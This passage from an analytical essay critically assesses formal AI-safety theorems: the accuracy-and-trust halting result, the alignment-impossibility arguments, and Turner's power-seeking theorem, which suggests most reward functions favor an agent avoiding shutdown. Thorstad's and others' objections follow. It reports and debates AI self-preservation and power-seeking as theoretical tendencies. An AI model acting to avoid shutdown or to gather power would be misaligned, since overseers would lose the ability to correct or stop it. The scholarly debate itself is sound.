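One of the tasks is to judge whether a program stops on every input. Let A be the system that does the judging. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G whose input is another program, P, together with what may be a record of A examining P. G works as follows:

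1. If the record is not genuine, or does not end with A concluding that P always stops, G stops immediately.
2. Otherwise, G runs P on that same input, and then outputs something different from P's output.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always stops. But A can never conclude this about G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that conclusion. G would then run itself on the same input and have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. So A has to abstain, even though anyone who assumes A is accurate can prove that G always stops.

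Panigrahy and Sharan summarize this by calling accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning "mutually incompatible". They distinguish their result from the argument of Lucas and Penrose, and say that less strict versions of the three properties could be compatible and still useful. Without these qualifications, a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that people will never be able to trust an AI system as capable as they are.

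The human advantage in the theorem comes from assuming that A is accurate. A can prove that if A is accurate, then G always stops. People who trust A also assume that A is accurate, so they can conclude that G always stops, but the definition doesn't require them to have a good reason for that assumption. A second AI system that made the same assumption could solve the problem too, so the advantage belongs to any outsider who trusts A, whether a person or a machine.

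The same thing can happen to a person. Suppose Alice never says anything false, and someone asks her, "Is it true that you will not answer yes to this question?" Both yes and no would be wrong, so she has to abstain, and everyone who knows she is accurate can then see that the correct answer was yes. This doesn't make them better reasoners than she is. By the paper's definition, though, one such question is enough to disqualify a system from human-level reasoning.

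Panigrahy and Sharan prove versions of the theorem that deal with two objections, that real computers are finite and that nobody expects perfect accuracy. One version concerns whether a program stops within T steps. Any deterministic, accurate and trusted system must abstain on some case unless it runs for almost T steps, although a person who trusts the system can settle that case with a short proof. If T is 10¹⁸ and the system takes a billion steps a second, running that long takes more than 30 years. Another version requires only that the system's stated probabilities be within 0.25 of the true ones. If the system always finishes its work, there is still a program that provably stops with at least 99 percent probability and on which the system always abstains.

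These versions still use programs that refer to the system's own verdicts. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that general-purpose systems might encounter such programs in practice. This is most likely when an AI system checks software that calls the same system. Even then, an accurate system fails by abstaining, which is usually the safe response. The theorem is a reason to have someone else check programs that depend on a system's own verdicts, but it does not show that people can't rely on the system for other work.

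### Counting policies and counting theorems

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from weaker reasoning. It argues that AI alignment faces fundamental barriers, partly because safe policies make up a vanishing share of all possible policies. But the same is true of almost anything useful. There are 2^1,024 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs, and only one of them correctly reports whether more than half of the inputs are yes, yet a programmer can write it in one line. The small share of safe policies would make them hard to find if developers picked policies at random.

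The paper also argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. Like Blum and Rivest's theorem about training, this does not show that the cases developers face are hard.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey is useful for finding impossibility results, but a long list of them is poor evidence that AI safety is impossible. The theorem about containment, the theorem about accuracy and trust, and Xu and colleagues' theorem about hallucination all rely on diagonalization, directly or through Turing's result, so they are not three independent reasons for pessimism. If the cases constructed in one theorem are unlike anything developers need to handle, the same is probably true of the others.

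### Most rewards favor staying on

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these are useful for almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of it into a theorem. The theorem is about an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

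Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or keep going and then settle forever in one of three other end states. It cares only about the reward in the state where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the optimal policy is to avoid shutdown.

The general proof compares assignments in pairs. If shutdown is best under an assignment, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes A best, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown. Each assignment that favors shutdown therefore has its own partner that favors staying on, so at least half of all assignments favor staying on. In this example, swaps with B and C give two more partners, making the ratio three to one. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense, comparing all the ways to shuffle a set of rewards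 among the states.

They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there, not counting the reward for the state itself. With a discount rate γ, which sets how much future rewards count, the formula is

power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V − R),

where R is the reward for the current state and V is the highest total of discounted rewards the agent can earn starting from it. Turner explains on his website, TurnTrout, that if rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of n averages n/(n + 1). When γ is close to 1, shutdown therefore has a power of 1/2, while a state from which the agent can still choose A, B or C has a power of 3/4.

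The action that leads to more power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example where it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for most it is a detour. The result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. In the example with three other end states, an agent that cares only about its next reward is as likely to prefer shutdown as staying on.

The paper states that its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. It acknowledges that designers usually try to choose good rewards, and that some ways of shuffling rewards may be more likely than others in practice. Yet it conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Making a forecast about real AI systems also requires assuming that training produces something like an optimal policy, that the policy's goals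 resemble a random choice among the shuffled rewards, and that avoiding shutdown involves taking power from people.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the last two of these premises. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but says this doesn't show that agents will pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money is useful to most people, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner's definition of power isn't enough to show this, since an agent that wants to save the whales also benefits from being better able to achieve its goals.

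Thorstad's most effective objection concerns how the theorem counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each of them, it might do something like count sheep. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favor entering Dreamland. A simplified version with separate end states shows the effect:

| End states outside | End states inside shutdown or Dreamland | Share of reward assignments that favor staying outside |
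|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 9 | 25% |

If these shares were real probabilities, developers could make AI safe by adding harmless states. If that seems absurd because an intelligent agent would see little difference between the states in Dreamland, then predicting what the agent would do takes more than counting states.

A defender can reply that realistic goals are often about things in the outside world. An agent that wants as many diamonds as possible would value all the states in Dreamland equally, so those states should count as one. This reply is plausible, and it explains why many agents might find shutdown unattractive. But it assumes something about what AI systems will want, and the shuffling was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

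Thorstad's other main objection is that shuffled goals may have little to do with the goals a trained system could easily have ended up with. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could conceivably have had the opposite preference, but a slightly different upbringing would not easily have given it to him. Listing more crimes he could commit adds bad ways to shuffle his values without making him more likely to be a criminal. He thinks an imperfectly trained superintelligent system could likewise learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting down.

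He supports this partly by asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This reply is evidence that the model understands the moral point, but weaker evidence about how a system would act on a long task when nobody had asked it about ethics.

Thorstad reports that Dmitri Gallow reached a related conclusion with a different formal model. Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options, but argues that disempowering people might not preserve them, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to keep options open also differs from a tendency to make them as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that showing that agents are dangerously power-seeking requires more substantial assumptions about what they want.

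### Turner's second thoughts and the remaining case

Turner has become one of the sharper critics of how people use his theorem. On his website, he now calls the focus on optimal policies "misleading" for thinking about alignment. On his TurnTrout page about a 2022 sequel, he says that the first paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as the goal a trained system pursues. In his view, reward is closer to a signal that controls how much each training example changes the network. A system trained with a certain reward may therefore end up pursuing a different goal, or no goal that definite. In another TurnTrout post, he writes that this mistake led him to spend thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems.

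The sequel, which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, drops the requirement that agents be optimal. It instead requires that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect it toward different outcomes. If the procedure is as easy to direct toward each of three other outcomes as toward shutdown, most settings will lead it away from shutdown. This result covers agents that settle for a good enough outcome and, under further assumptions, some trained agents. Turner still thinks the results are informative about the default incentives of systems that make decisions based on things such as how many diamonds will exist. But the sequel still counts settings, so it does not establish which ones training will produce.

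Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár addressed that question in 2023. They considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent learns one of these at random. They proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation when it can. Their result is more relevant to trained systems than results based on shuffling all possible rewards. But Thorstad's objection could still apply, because training may strongly favor some of the goals that fit instead of selecting one at random.

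Other defenders rely less on theorems. In the LessWrong discussion *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, one participant says the real problem is that we lack any good technical method for shaping an AI's motives precisely. This claim is about current engineering, so evidence could support or undermine it. If it is right, the theorem adds a reason to worry about AIs resisting shutdown in particular, because staying on helps with many of the goals that imprecise training might produce.

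In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but that the claim may have limited predictive value. The same seems true of Turner's theorem. It refutes the idea that an AI would resist shutdown only if someone gave it a survival instinct. In the example with four end states, staying on is optimal in 18 of the 24 cases, even though no reward is attached to survival itself. But the theorem doesn't give the probability that a future system will seek power.

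### What high stakes change

Overreading these theorems could do harm. CSER points out that if popular accounts of the containment paper were right, society would have to move resources away from formal verification and AI safety, because their basic problems would be unsolvable. Overreading the power-seeking theorem could lead governments to adopt costly policies against a danger nobody has established. Thorstad notes that concern about existential risk from AI has already led to an international summit and more than $600 million in funding for one organization, and he thinks concern on this scale needs an argument of matching strength.

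Dismissing the theorems is also risky. Someone who ignores undecidability might trust a company that claims its scanner can detect every harmful program, and someone who ignores Turner's theorem might not test whether a system accepts shutdown because they assume that machines, which don't fear death, won't resist it. CSER rejects the claim that containment is impossible, but calls the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

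High stakes change how likely a danger has to be before it is worth acting on, but they don't make a premise more likely to be true. Suppose a test for shutdown resistance costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion if the system did resist. The test is worth its cost if the chance of resistance is above 1 in 10,000. A theorem with serious gaps could reasonably persuade someone that the chance is at least that high. The same theorem would be much weaker support for stopping a whole line of research, which might cost billions of dollars or delay useful medicines. Thorstad's demand for a strong argument is reasonable for expensive policies, but too strict for cheap precautions.

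The stakes also affect whether a worst-case theorem is relevant. Such a theorem is good evidence against a guarantee that a system can't fail, though it is poor evidence that the system will fail. Nobody needs that guarantee for a spam filter. If a developer cites an automated checker's approval as the reason to release a system that could kill many people, the guarantee matters, and undecidability is a good reason to ask which programs the checker gets wrong.
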